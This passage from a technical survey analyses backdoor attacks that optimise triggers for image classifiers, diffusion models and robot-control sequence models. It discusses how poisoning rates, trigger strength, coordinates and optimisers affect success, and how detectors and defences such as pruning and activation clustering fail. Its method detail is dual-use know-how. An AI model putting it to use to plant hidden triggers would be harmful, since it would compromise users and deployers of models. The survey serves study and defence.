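An earlier attack of this type, TUAP, added the perturbation to source-class images and changed their labels to the target, with success rates of 96% to 100% on CIFAR-10. Lederer and colleagues studied a harder, "clean-label" setting, in which every poisoned image must keep its correct label. They added the perturbation to target-class images amounting to about 1% of the training set. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on an average of 78.7% of triggered source images, but on only about a quarter for some pairs of classes. Lederer and colleagues suspected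 that the network could classify the digits in those pairs so easily that it did not need to learn the trigger.

To remedy this, they add a second optimisation that adjusts each poisoned image, within a budget, so that training on it changes the network's weights in roughly the same direction as training directly on the attacker's goal would. They measure this alignment by the cosine between the two weight gradients and optimise it with SGD. This raised the average on MNIST to 97.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

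They also tested how much optimising the trigger contributes. The next table compares an optimised 8 by 8 patch with a patch of the same size whose colours were chosen by hand. Both were tested with the same surrogates and the same method of crafting the poisoned images. The figures are percentage success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over 24 pairs of classes.

| Network | Hand-chosen patch | Optimised patch |
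|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.42 | 95.92 |
| VGG11 | 25.25 | 97.35 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 15.00 | 41.68 |

The average gain is about 46 percentage points, though some of it may come from the patch's direct effect on any network, poisoned or not. The weak result on MobileNet-V2 is consistent with this. Lederer and colleagues found that the attack did well where the universal perturbation itself did well, and the perturbation did badly on MobileNet-V2. With a full-image trigger, the choice of surrogate also mattered. Triggers from ResNet-18 succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against MobileNet-V2, but triggers from MobileNet-V2 succeeded in only 32.4% against ResNet-18.

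Optimised triggers can look better in experiments than they would be in practice if the experiments assume generous access to data. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares several triggers when the attacker can poison only a little data. Universal perturbations remained relatively effective, but the researchers attribute this to a surrogate trained on the victim's entire training set, which an attacker may not have.

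### Diffusion models

Diffusion models provide a current example of optimising the trigger on the clean model first. These models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A backdoored diffusion model produces ordinary images from ordinary noise, but it produces a particular target image when the attacker adds a trigger to the starting noise.

There is no class label here, so the objective has to change. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, minimise

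E‖ yₜ − M(z + δ, t) ‖²,

where z is random noise, M(z + δ, t) is the partly denoised image that the clean model has reached at step t, and yₜ is the target image with the amount of noise appropriate to that step. The average runs over z and t. A trigger that makes this distance small already steers the clean model towards the target, so the later fine-tuning has less to change.

Truong and Le use projected gradient descent without the sign function or momentum. Each step follows the raw gradient, clips every entry to between −0.15 and 0.15, and then keeps only the 20% of entries with the largest absolute values. A single sign step from zero would give all entries with a non-zero gradient the same absolute value, so they could not be ranked this way.

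The table compares TooBad with two other attacks on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model by the percentage of triggered samples that closely matched the target. VillanDiffusion uses a picture of a stop sign as its trigger, and UIBDiffusion uses a universal perturbation computed on an image classifier.

| Poisoned share of the data | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 68 |
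| 1% | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 5% | 38 | 16 | 98 |
| 10% | 96 | 74 | 99 |

UIBDiffusion did worse than the unoptimised stop sign at 5% and 10%. A universal perturbation for a classifier therefore may not be a good trigger for a diffusion model, and the objective has to match the model under attack. TooBad's optimiser probably explains only part of its lead, because the attack also blends its trigger into the whole of each poisoned image, while VillanDiffusion uses a patch.

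The search took about 5 minutes for 50 iterations, compared with roughly 2 hours for the fine-tuning that plants the backdoor. The low poisoning rates were not enough for every type of diffusion model. On noise-conditional score networks, which have a related design, TooBad had to poison 25% of the data to reach a success rate of 69%, although the other two attacks failed completely at that level.

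### Optimising the trigger and the model in turn

A trigger optimised on the clean model may work less well on the backdoored model, because training changes the gradients that the search relied on. TrojanNN, an early attack with an optimised trigger, has this weakness because it sets the trigger's pixel values to activate certain neurons before it retrains the network. After retraining, the trigger may activate different neurons.

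Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, optimise both together. Their framework, Input Model Co-optimization (IMC), is a two-level problem:

minimise over θ: E[ minimum over x′ of J(x′, c; θ) ].

IMC's inner problem changes each input within a perturbation budget, and its outer problem changes the weights while limiting how much the model's answers to other inputs change. IMC is an ordinary adversarial attack if the weights are fixed, a poisoning attack if the inputs are fixed, and a backdoor attack if all inputs must share one perturbation and one target class. Both problems lower the same loss, whereas in adversarial training, which has the same nested form, the inner problem raises the loss and the outer problem lowers it.

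Pang and colleagues solve the problem approximately by alternating between the two levels. For single inputs, the inner level runs PGD with plain sign updates, and the outer level retrains the model on ordinary data mixed with copies of the current adversarial input. The procedure typically converged in fewer than 20 rounds.

Changing the input and the model together achieved more than changing either alone. On a traffic-sign classifier, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. When the attack could also perturb the input by 5% of what an adversarial attack alone would need, that small loss fell by more than 48%. In a test on images of skin lesions, the adversarial attack alone gave the target class a probability of about 0.25, poisoning alone gave it about 0.4, and the two together, at the same limits, gave it more than 0.8.

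Pang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Poisoning has to bend the decision boundary around the target input, and the resulting bulge also captures other inputs. They model the bulge as the cap of a sphere in d dimensions. If the attacker moves the input a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the cap needs only (1 − z) of its original height. The volume of a shallow cap is proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2, so the benefit grows quickly with dimension. In 50 dimensions, moving the input a tenth of the way reduces the volume by about 93%. Real decision boundaries are not spherical and real data are not evenly spread, so the model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

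To optimise a trigger, Pang and colleagues alternate between updating the patch, its mask and the model's weights. They update the patch and mask with Adam, which keeps a moving average of past gradients, as momentum does, and divides each coordinate by the square root of a moving average of its squared gradients. The resulting attack, TrojanNN*, had a success rate 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN on traffic signs and 36 points higher on CIFAR-10, in examples where both had the same trigger size and transparency. TrojanNN* starts from TrojanNN's finished trigger, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of alternation from that of extra optimisation.

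### Weakening the image so that the model learns the trigger

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses adversarial perturbations differently, without optimising the trigger. Turner et al. started from a weakness of the BadNets attack, which gives its poisoned images false labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank by loss a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. Inspecting the 300 or so images with the highest loss would have uncovered about 20 of the poisoned ones, with plainly wrong labels.

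Using only correctly labelled images avoids this, but the attack then usually fails. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird by its ordinary features, so training does little to make it associate a pattern in the corner with the label "bird".

The researchers therefore made the images harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they ran 100 steps of PGD on each image to raise the loss of an independent, adversarially trained network. The perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 300, or about 5.4 levels per colour value on average, and the images still looked correctly labelled to them. With 75 such images, 1.5% of the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes. The trigger itself was a fixed black-and-white pattern.

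Measurements during training support the explanation. The network's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so it was relying on the trigger to classify them. Adding a little random noise to the images beneath the trigger strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that an image with no recognisable features teaches the network to use the trigger only when nothing else is available. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the network learns to follow the trigger even when other features point to a different class, as they do in a triggered test image.

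Li and colleagues have a similar aim but use a different loss. They use CLIP, a general model trained on image-text pairs, and perturb each image until CLIP gives every class about the same score. They take 50 sign steps, again without momentum, within a budget of ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

### Why a stronger training trigger can reduce success

The trigger in the training data can be weaker than the one used at test time. Turner and colleagues trained networks with a faint trigger that changed pixels by 16 levels. Wherever this trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full black-and-white pattern at test time raised the success rate to almost 100%.

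Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study the reverse case. They vary the strength of the training trigger and keep the strength of the test trigger fixed, as it might be by the size of a sticker on a road sign. Their model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, whose inputs are Gaussian with means u and −u respectively and the same covariance matrix. The attacker takes a fraction of the training examples, all from the negative class, adds s · v to each, where s is the training strength and v is a unit vector, and relabels them as positive. The victim then fits a linear classifier with weights w, using a convex loss and a penalty on large weights.

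A triggered negative example has an average score of s_test(w·v) − w·u, and the attack succeeds when the score is positive. The success rate is therefore

ASR = Φ( ( s_test(w·v) − w·u ) / σ ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the score and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attacker wants w·v, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction, to be as large as possible.

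When s is zero, the poisoned examples contain no trigger, and the classifier learns nothing about it. As s rises, the trigger becomes useful for fitting the false labels, and w·v increases. Once s is large, even a small w·v gives the poisoned examples a high enough score. Increasing w·v further would barely reduce their loss, and the penalty on large weights pushes it down. The test trigger keeps its old strength, so it moves the score less than before.

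For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues derive the approximate formula

w·v = As / (B + Ds²),

where A, B and D are positive and do not depend on s. It peaks at s = √(B/D). At twice that strength, w·v is 80% of its maximum, and at ten times it is about 20%. For the logistic loss, w·v also peaks at a finite strength, then falls towards zero at least as fast as (log s)/s. Meanwhile w·u tends to rise, which lowers the success rate further.

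The result depends on holding the test trigger fixed. Under the squared loss, the product s(w·v) keeps rising towards a limit, so a test trigger as strong as the training one would not lose its effect on the score.

Classical statistics assumes far more training examples than dimensions. Flynn and colleagues instead let the number of dimensions n and the number of training examples N grow together, with n/N approaching a constant κ. Each weight then has a small sampling error, but there are so many weights that their combined error adds noise to the score in proportion to κ. On two CIFAR-10 classes, with κ about 0.32, this noise made up 19.7% of the score's variance.

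The peak in attack success does not depend on this regime, since it also appears when N is much larger than n. The sampling noise does explain why clean accuracy rises with s. Strong triggers make the poisoned examples easy to fit, so these examples interfere less with what the classifier learns about the real classes, and w·u increases. In the classical limit, the score's standard deviation eventually rises in the same proportion, so accuracy stays the same. But when the amount of sampling noise is fixed, a larger w·u makes the classifier more accurate.

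Flynn and colleagues also find that, for the squared loss, the best direction for a trigger of given strength is the one in which the data vary least. This is because the classifier can give weight to that direction without adding much variation to its scores.

Experiments on a ResNet-18 showed the same patterns outside the linear setting. The network distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the training data poisoned and a 2 by 2 pixel trigger in one corner. As the training strength increased, attack success rose and then fell, while clean accuracy rose, with both averaged over 25 runs.

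The theory applies less directly to optimised triggers. It assumes that v is almost perpendicular to the difference between the classes. This is reasonable for a patch chosen by hand, since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. But the input gradient of a linear classifier is a multiple of w, and a clean classifier's w overlaps with the difference between the classes. A trigger computed from that gradient therefore violates the assumption, and its best strength remains an open question.

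### A comparison of optimisers

None of these attacks uses MI-FGSM, so they provide little evidence about whether momentum helps to find triggers. *IOTM* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its Iterative Optimization Trigger Method uses feedback from a model's predictions to search for a trigger, without altering the model or its training data. In this report's terms, it looks for a targeted perturbation that works on a clean model. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 62% to 100%, depending on the class.

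An ablation on CIFAR-100 changed the optimiser:

| Optimiser | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Adam | 81.25 |
| SGD with momentum | 46.87 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.12 |

Allowing for rounding, all three rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests 26, 15 and 1 successes in 32 attempts. If so, the standard error of the middle rate is about 9 percentage points. The gap between SGD with and without momentum is still far too large to be due to chance, and the gap between Adam and SGD with momentum is about three standard errors.

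The ablation provides evidence about momentum because the two versions of SGD differ only in whether they accumulate past gradients. It does not test MI-FGSM, which also normalises each gradient and takes the sign of the sum. At a decay factor of 0.9, momentum can make SGD's steps up to ten times as long, whereas MI-FGSM's steps stay the same size. Unless the learning rates were tuned separately, plain SGD may have failed only because its steps were too small, and a higher learning rate might have removed much of the difference in results.

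Adam is closer to MI-FGSM than either version of SGD is, because it accumulates gradients and its step size depends little on the gradient's scale. If both of its moving averages covered only the current step, it would reduce to a plain sign step. Its lead in the ablation could therefore come from normalised steps, momentum or both. To separate these effects, we would need one run with sign steps alone and another with the same α and a non-zero μ.

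## Learned triggers in continuous control

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses MI-FGSM itself, unlike the trigger attacks described so far, to plant backdoors in models that control simulated robots. Such a model outputs an action made up of several real numbers, such as the torque at each joint, rather than a class from a list. The attacker wants all of these numbers to take chosen values when the trigger appears. The attack often works, but its success depends heavily on which parts of the input carry the trigger and which action the attacker chooses.

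### Controllers that predict the next action

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded trajectories, which list the state, action and reward at every time step. Most offline methods estimate how much future reward each action will bring and favour the actions with the highest estimates.

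The Decision Transformer (2021) treats the problem as sequence prediction instead. Its input is the recent states and actions and the return-to-go, the total reward still to come. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. When the model controls a robot, the user sets the initial return-to-go to the total reward they want, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives. Dai and colleagues gave their models a context of 20 time steps.

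Many backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning raise the reward for the attacker's chosen action. This has little benefit against a Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions instead of maximising reward. Dai and colleagues changed the rewards attached to the target action and found almost no effect on the backdoor or normal performance. For conventional offline methods, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *CS-GBA* that existing attacks typically perform poorly against safety-constrained algorithms such as CQL, and propose a gradient-guided attack that selects critical samples.

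### Altering a finished model

In TrojanTO, the attacker obtains a trained model, changes its weights and passes it on, for example through a website where researchers share models. The attacker does not need the original training data, but does need ten trajectories, which they could collect by running the model a few times. They must also be able to alter the state the model receives once it is in use.

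In the experiments, Dai and colleagues drew the ten trajectories from the original dataset instead of collecting new ones. The datasets contain 3,318 trajectories on average, so the paper's "poisoning rate" is 0.3%, ranging from about 0.1% for the largest dataset to 1.7% for the smallest. This rate is not directly comparable with the 10% needed by Baffle, an earlier attack, because Baffle poisons a dataset before the victim trains on it, whereas TrojanTO's attacker does the training and can reuse the same ten trajectories as often as necessary.

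The attack first discards short trajectories, on the assumption that longer ones show more successful behaviour. It then makes two copies of each training batch and leaves one unchanged. In the other, it adds the trigger δ to the state at a single, randomly chosen time step. Two losses guide the training:

- The backdoor loss, L_p, is the squared distance between the model's action at the triggered step and the target action a†.
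- The clean loss, L_c, is the usual squared error between predicted and recorded actions on the unchanged copy.

The model's weights are trained to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, while the trigger affects only L_p. Like IMC, the co-optimisation method that inspired it, TrojanTO alternates between optimising the trigger and the model. It takes several MI-FGSM steps on the trigger with the model fixed, then several training steps on the model with the trigger fixed. Halfway through the training budget, it freezes the trigger and trains only the model.

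The trigger steps use the batch form of the MI-FGSM update, with L_p as the loss and fixed limits on each trigger coordinate. The attacker wants to lower L_p, so the update has to subtract the sign step, but the paper prints a plus sign, which would move the action away from the target. The algorithm in the appendix only names the trigger-learning routine, so it does not show which sign the experiments used.

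In most experiments the trigger occupies only three coordinates of the state, so the cosine between a sign step and the gradient is at least 1/√3, or about 0.58. The poor step directions possible in high-dimensional images therefore cannot explain why some of these triggers fail.

### Every component has to match

Dai and colleagues activate the trigger once in each of 100 test episodes. The attack succeeds if

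|aⱼ − a†ⱼ| ≤ τ for every component j,

where a is the model's action and τ is a tolerance. One component outside the tolerance makes the whole attempt a failure. The paper gives no value for τ, although a larger tolerance would raise every success rate.

This criterion becomes harder to meet as the number of components grows. Suppose each component falls within the tolerance 90% of the time, independently of the others. An action with 3 components then meets the criterion 73% of the time, compared with 53% for 6 components and 8% for 24. For an action with 24 components to meet it 90% of the time, each component would have to fall within the tolerance 99.6% of the time.

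Real components may not be independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the joint rate would be 90% for any number of components. If their failures never coincided, it would be 40% for 6 components, and with 24 it could fall to zero. The average accuracy per component is therefore a poor guide to the success rate unless a study also measures how often components fail together.

### Results on six tasks

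Dai and colleagues tested three sequence models: the Decision Transformer (DT), the Graph Decision Transformer (GDT), which represents the input sequence as a causal graph, and the Decision ConvFormer (DC), which replaces attention with local convolutions. They trained each model with three random seeds on six simulated tasks.

The experiments used three target actions. The first sets every component to 1, the edge of the action range. The second, called "arithmetic", is the sequence 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cut to the length of the action. The third is a fixed list of random numbers. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all tasks and models.

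| Attack | All ones | Arithmetic | Fixed random | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baffle | 86 | 11 | 13 | 36.9 |
| IMC | 84 | 36 | 53 | 57.5 |
| TrojanTO | 98 | 55 | 63 | 71.9 |

TrojanTO also did the least damage to normal performance. Its models kept 91.4% of the clean models' return on average, against 85.3% for IMC and 79.2% for Baffle. There were exceptions, such as the Decision Transformer on a kitchen task, which kept only 45.5% after TrojanTO but more after either of the other attacks.

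Some of the baseline figures contain errors. For the Decision Transformer with the all-ones target, Baffle's success rate and normal performance seem to be swapped on three tasks, since another table in the paper gives them the other way round. Correcting this would lower Baffle's average success rate to about 33%. For the Decision ConvFormer, Baffle and IMC have identical results to three decimal places on the same three tasks, so at least one set is probably a copy. Even if IMC had succeeded every time on those tasks, its average would rise only to 58.5%, still well below TrojanTO's.

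The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives TrojanTO's success rates in per cent, averaged over the three targets.

| Task | Action components | DT | GDT | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 | 36.2 | 50.8 | 93.1 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 6 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 6 | 99.0 | 41.8 | 99.5 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 8 | 29.6 | 33.4 | 57.2 |
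| Kitchen (robot arm) | 9 | 96.9 | 88.9 | 96.0 |
| Pen (robot hand) | 24 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 42.8 |

Success does not always fall as the number of components grows. With the fixed random target, the attack on the Decision Transformer succeeded in 98.3% of attempts on Pen, which has 24 components, but in 6.7% on Hopper, which has three. If components were independent, these figures would correspond to success rates per component of more than 99.9% on Pen and about 41% on Hopper. The joint test makes precise control harder in principle, but the task, model and target evidently matter more in these results.

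Pen also lowers the averages for a reason unrelated to the quality of the attacks. All three methods scored zero on it with the arithmetic target in every model. That target sequence would reach 2.3 at its 24th component, but the action range seems to end at 1, so the target action may have been impossible. Leaving those cases out would raise TrojanTO's average to about 76%.

An attacker can prolong a backdoor's effect by repeating the trigger or by training the model to continue the target action after a single trigger. In a comparison of activation patterns, triggering the backdoor for ten consecutive steps reduced the agent's return to about 2% of normal, while five steps left it at 77%. Dai and colleagues also trained a persistent version, in which one trigger produces the target action for up to 15 further steps. It worked almost as well as the original on the three locomotion tasks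 with the all-ones target. The effect cannot continue once the triggered state has left the model's context.

### What the ablations test

Dai and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time. The figures are percentages averaged over all tasks, models and targets.

| Version | Attack success | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full TrojanTO | 71.9 | 91.4 |
| No filtering of trajectories | 67.8 | 85.0 |
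| Trigger on every state in the poisoned copy | 52.8 | 83.6 |
| Trigger optimised first, then the model | 50.7 | 91.1 |

Alternating between optimising the trigger and changing the model made the largest difference to attack success. When the attacker performed the same number of trigger steps but finished them before changing the model, success fell from 71.3% to 43.7% for the Decision Transformer, from 63.1% to 47.0% for the GDT and from 81.4% to 61.4% for the DC. This supports the concern that a trigger optimised on a clean model may work less well on the altered one.

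On the three locomotion tasks, success rose from 59% without alternation to 78% with 2 alternations and 80% with 10, then fell to 66% with 100 and 53% with 10,000. The trigger and the model may have too little time to adapt to each other when both change so often. The algorithm doesn't show whether MI-FGSM's running sum carries over between phases. If it restarts from zero each time, momentum can have little effect in short phases.

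Placing the trigger on every state instead of just one lowered the Decision Transformer's success rate only slightly, from 71.3% to 70.1%, but halved the GDT's, from 63.1% to 31.2%. Triggering one state resembles the test, in which a triggered state follows a run of ordinary ones.

Filtering out short trajectories preserved normal performance but did not always help the attack. On AntMaze, removing the filter raised the attack success rate in all three models, from 29.6% to 65.7% in the Decision Transformer. On Hopper, removing it lowered the Decision Transformer's rate from 36.2% to 1.9%. The average gain of about four percentage points therefore combines large effects in opposite directions.

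Extra data barely improved attack success. On Hopper, increasing the number of trajectories from 10 to 500 raised the average success rate from 65% to 68% and normal performance from 87% to 100%. For the arithmetic target, success was 48% with 10 trajectories and 50% with 500, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain why that target is difficult.

None of these ablations tests how much momentum contributes to TrojanTO. Both the alternating version and the trigger-first version use MI-FGSM, and the paper does not compare it with plain sign steps or Adam. The paper also does not report testing different values of μ, which was 0.9 in the experiments whose settings the appendix gives. TrojanTO's lead over IMC does not isolate the effect of momentum, because the two attacks differ in several other ways.

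### Trigger values and trigger coordinates

The closest the paper comes to testing MI-FGSM is comparing learned triggers with fixed ones. All the triggers occupied state coordinates 8, 9 and 10, and the attacker wanted the arithmetic action. Dai and colleagues set each trigger before training the model, so the comparison involves no alternation. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
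|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 0.0 | 61.7 |
| Values used by Baffle | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| State from the dataset with an action near the target | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned with MI-FGSM | 55.7 | 36.7 |
| Values far outside the normal range | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The learned trigger was the only one that worked on both tasks, but the hand-chosen trigger did much better on Walker2d. It also did slightly better there than the full alternating attack, which reached 56.9% with the same coordinates and target. Optimisation found a usable trigger where guesses failed, but it did not reliably find the best one.

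The learned triggers were also larger than the hand-chosen ones. Their values were (−5.65, 6.80, −8.51) on HalfCheetah and (−3.75, −9.80, −9.80) on Walker2d, with Euclidean lengths about two and three times those of the hand-chosen triggers, respectively. Size alone was not enough, since values of 100 and −100 failed completely, but a fair test of the optimiser would compare triggers of equal size.

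It is unclear which settings produced the learned values. For other Walker2d experiments, the appendix gives a step size of 0.001, with 20 trigger steps in each of 300 rounds. Those steps could move a coordinate by at most 6 units, so the search that reached −9.80 must have used other settings or started well away from zero.

Trigger placement has an even larger effect. The next table gives percentage success rates for TrojanTO with alternation, again with the arithmetic target. Both tasks have 17 state coordinates.

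| Trigger coordinates | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 43.5 | 4.7 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 48.0 | 56.9 |
| 10, 12, 16 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 1, 10, 14 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| All | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HalfCheetah, the attack had a 91.5% success rate with the trigger on coordinates 1, 2 and 3, but failed completely with it on coordinates 1, 10 and 14. Dai and colleagues used coordinates 1, 2 and 3 in their later experiments, so the main results show how the attack performs when the coordinates are chosen favourably. An attacker could also find good coordinates by trial and error, but there are 680 ways to choose three of the 17, and each trial requires running the attack and testing the model.

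The search failed when it could change all coordinates, even though good triggers still existed, because an attacker who controls every coordinate can reproduce any three-coordinate trigger by leaving the other entries at zero. The sign step may be part of the reason for the failure, since it takes a full step even in coordinates that hardly affect the action. The resulting state may be unlike anything in the training data. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require repeating the search with steps that preserve the gradient's magnitudes.

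Two measures failed to predict which state coordinates would work as triggers. The first was Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to show which parts of an image influence a classifier, adapted to the states in Walker2d. Triggers on the three most influential coordinates and on the three least influential ones both did worse than triggers on randomly chosen coordinates. The second measure, based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, did not correlate with success. A large gradient shows that a small change to a coordinate affects the current action, but not that retraining can tie a much larger change to a different action.

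### Targets inside the action range

The success rate also depends on which target action the attacker chooses. In an experiment on Hopper, TrojanTO succeeded 100% of the time when every target component was 1 or every component was −1. It succeeded 51.3% of the time when every component was 0, and 41.3% with the fixed random target. The same experiment used Baffle instead of TrojanTO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Targets at the edges of the range succeeded at least 99.3% of the time in those environments, while an all-zero target succeeded 77.7% of the time on HalfCheetah and 11.0% on Walker2d.

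A likely reason is that the output layer makes the edge of the range easy to reach. The standard Decision Transformer passes each output through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. If the tolerance τ is 0.1, the output hits a target of 1 whenever the input to tanh is above about 1.47, so any large enough increase in the input succeeds. To hit a target of 0, the input must lie between about −0.1 and 0.1, and too large a change overshoots.

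Several earlier attacks on reinforcement learning used a fixed target such as 1, so their success rates may be weak evidence of whether an attacker could make a robot perform a chosen, moderate movement. For the same reason, TrojanTO's average success rate over its three targets is more useful than its 98% success rate with the all-ones target.

### Choosing the coordinate with Shapley values

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the trigger's coordinate and its value separately. It studies agents that learn by interacting with a simulated environment, using three common algorithms, PPO, TRPO and A2C. During training, once the agent's normal performance has stopped improving, the attacker designs the trigger and then inserts it into some states. The attacker also gives a high reward for the target action and sometimes replaces the agent's action with it.

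The attacker chooses a state coordinate by estimating each coordinate's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much that coordinate contributes to the policy's output. The method keeps some coordinates of a state, replaces the rest with their average values and records the output. It repeats this for many combinations and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients estimate each coordinate's contribution. The attacker then averages the absolute contributions over many states and selects the coordinate with the highest average.

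The search for the trigger value then uses heavy-ball momentum, without MI-FGSM's normalisation or sign step, and clips the value to the coordinate's valid range. For a continuous action, the loss is the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the target. The search uses one representative state by default but can average over several.

The results depend strongly on the learning algorithm. On Hopper, the success rate was 98.3% with PPO, 78.3% with TRPO and 59.3% with A2C. On HalfCheetah, it was 89.4%, 76.4% and 53.8%, respectively. These tasks run in a different simulator from TrojanTO's, and the attacks start from different assumptions, so the percentages do not show which attack is stronger.

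For PPO agents on four tasks, triggers on coordinates with higher Shapley values generally scored better on a measure that combines attack success with normal performance. The score fell below 0.2 out of 1 on some coordinates with low Shapley values. In TrojanTO, by contrast, gradient-based importance did not predict success. A Shapley value measures the effect of replacing a coordinate altogether, which is closer to what a large trigger does than a tiny change is. But the two studies also used different models and training methods, and neither tried both measures on the same agents.

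TooBadRL's attack still worked when the trigger covered every coordinate. On Hopper, attack success was 96.7% with the best single coordinate and 98.2% with all of them, although normal performance fell from 100% to 95.8%. The failure of all-coordinate triggers in TrojanTO therefore does not generalise to all control tasks. TooBadRL's attacker can reward and impose the target action throughout training, which may make the precise trigger less important.

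The trigger's value still mattered. On Hopper, the combined score was 0.98 with an optimised value, 0.73 with the midpoint of the coordinate's range and 0.41 with its maximum. Optimising the value again as training continued raised the score by at most 0.002 on the four tasks, even with 100 repetitions, whereas alternation added 21 percentage points to TrojanTO's success rate. However, the scores in TooBadRL were already above 0.97, so there was little room for improvement. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared their optimiser only with simple rules for choosing a value, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of momentum either.

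### Noise and defences

A physical sensor would rarely reproduce a trigger exactly, so Dai and colleagues tested inexact triggers by multiplying each trigger coordinate by a random factor close to 1. With errors of up to 10%, success stayed at 100% on HalfCheetah and fell from 89.5% to 87.0% on Hopper and from 98.0% to 77.7% on Walker2d. These tests used the all-ones target and the favourable coordinates 1, 2 and 3, and added no noise to the rest of the state, so they do not show how a trigger for an interior action would perform on a noisy robot.

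Tolerance to noise means that nearby patterns also activate the backdoor. This makes the attack easier to use, but also gives a defender more patterns that could reveal the backdoor.

The defence experiments are similarly narrow, covering only the Decision Transformer with one random seed and the all-ones target. Pruning removes neurons in the hope of removing the backdoor with them. Removing the 20% of neurons whose activity changed most when the trigger appeared lowered attack success from 100% to 33.3%, but also lowered normal performance from 72.3% to 37.9%. This method needs triggered inputs, which a defender would not normally have. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights did not reduce attack success.

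Another defence projects each state onto the few directions in which clean states vary most. Keeping five or eight directions reduced attack success to zero, but removed so much of the state that the agent kept no more than 8.3% of its normal performance. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the same type of defence on TooBadRL, it removed too little of the trigger. Their combined score fell by less than 6%, which means that both the backdoor and normal behaviour largely survived. Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, found none of TooBadRL's triggers.

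Detectors based on the model's internal activity also did badly against TrojanTO. Spectral analysis flags activity that deviates from the normal pattern. At one threshold, it caught every triggered input on HalfCheetah with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but none on Hopper or Walker2d. Activation clustering, which looks for separate groups of activity, found no triggered inputs. Dai and colleagues suggest that the differences between states, actions and returns inside the model hide the smaller change caused by the trigger. However, their supporting plot compares clean and backdoored models on clean trajectories, so it does not directly show the trigger's effect.

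Fine-tuning was the most effective defence. On HalfCheetah, Dai and colleagues continued training the backdoored model on ten clean trajectories, the same number the attack had used. After 10,000 steps, a tenth of the original training, attack success had fallen to 4.0%, while normal performance was still 91.7%. But the model's triggered actions remained close to the target. The success test counts an action just outside the tolerance as a failure, so a rate near zero does not prove that the trigger has stopped affecting the model's actions. A defender would also need to measure how far the trigger still moves the action.

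*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) avoids the retraining that fine-tuning requires by treating backdoor detection as a planning problem. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves through repeated trials, to find and neutralise backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents while they are in use.

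## Telling a backdoor trigger from an ordinary adversarial perturbation

An optimised trigger may also mislead a model without a backdoor. A high attack success rate on a backdoored model can therefore result from the backdoor, a weakness the model already had, or both. Universal perturbations raise this problem, though hand-chosen patches seldom do.

Ordinary training can also leave a model with a pattern that works like a trigger. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph. A face-recognition model may then give that person's name to anyone who wears them. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that process program code, calls such weaknesses "natural backdoors".

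### The clean-model control

To separate the effect of a backdoor from that of an ordinary adversarial perturbation, a researcher can apply the same trigger δ to the same test inputs and run them through the clean model the attacker started from, the altered model, and other independently trained clean models.

Suppose that δ succeeds 60% of the time on the clean model and 95% of the time on the altered one. The alteration added 35 percentage points out of a possible 40. The 95% figure alone would overstate the backdoor's effect, because δ would have worked on most of those inputs without the alteration.

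Comparing the results input by input shows more exactly how often the alteration made δ work. The perturbation failed on 40% of the inputs with the clean model and on 5% with the altered model. If that 5% falls entirely within the 40%, the alteration made δ work on 35% of the inputs. If some or all of it falls outside, the figure is higher, up to 40%.

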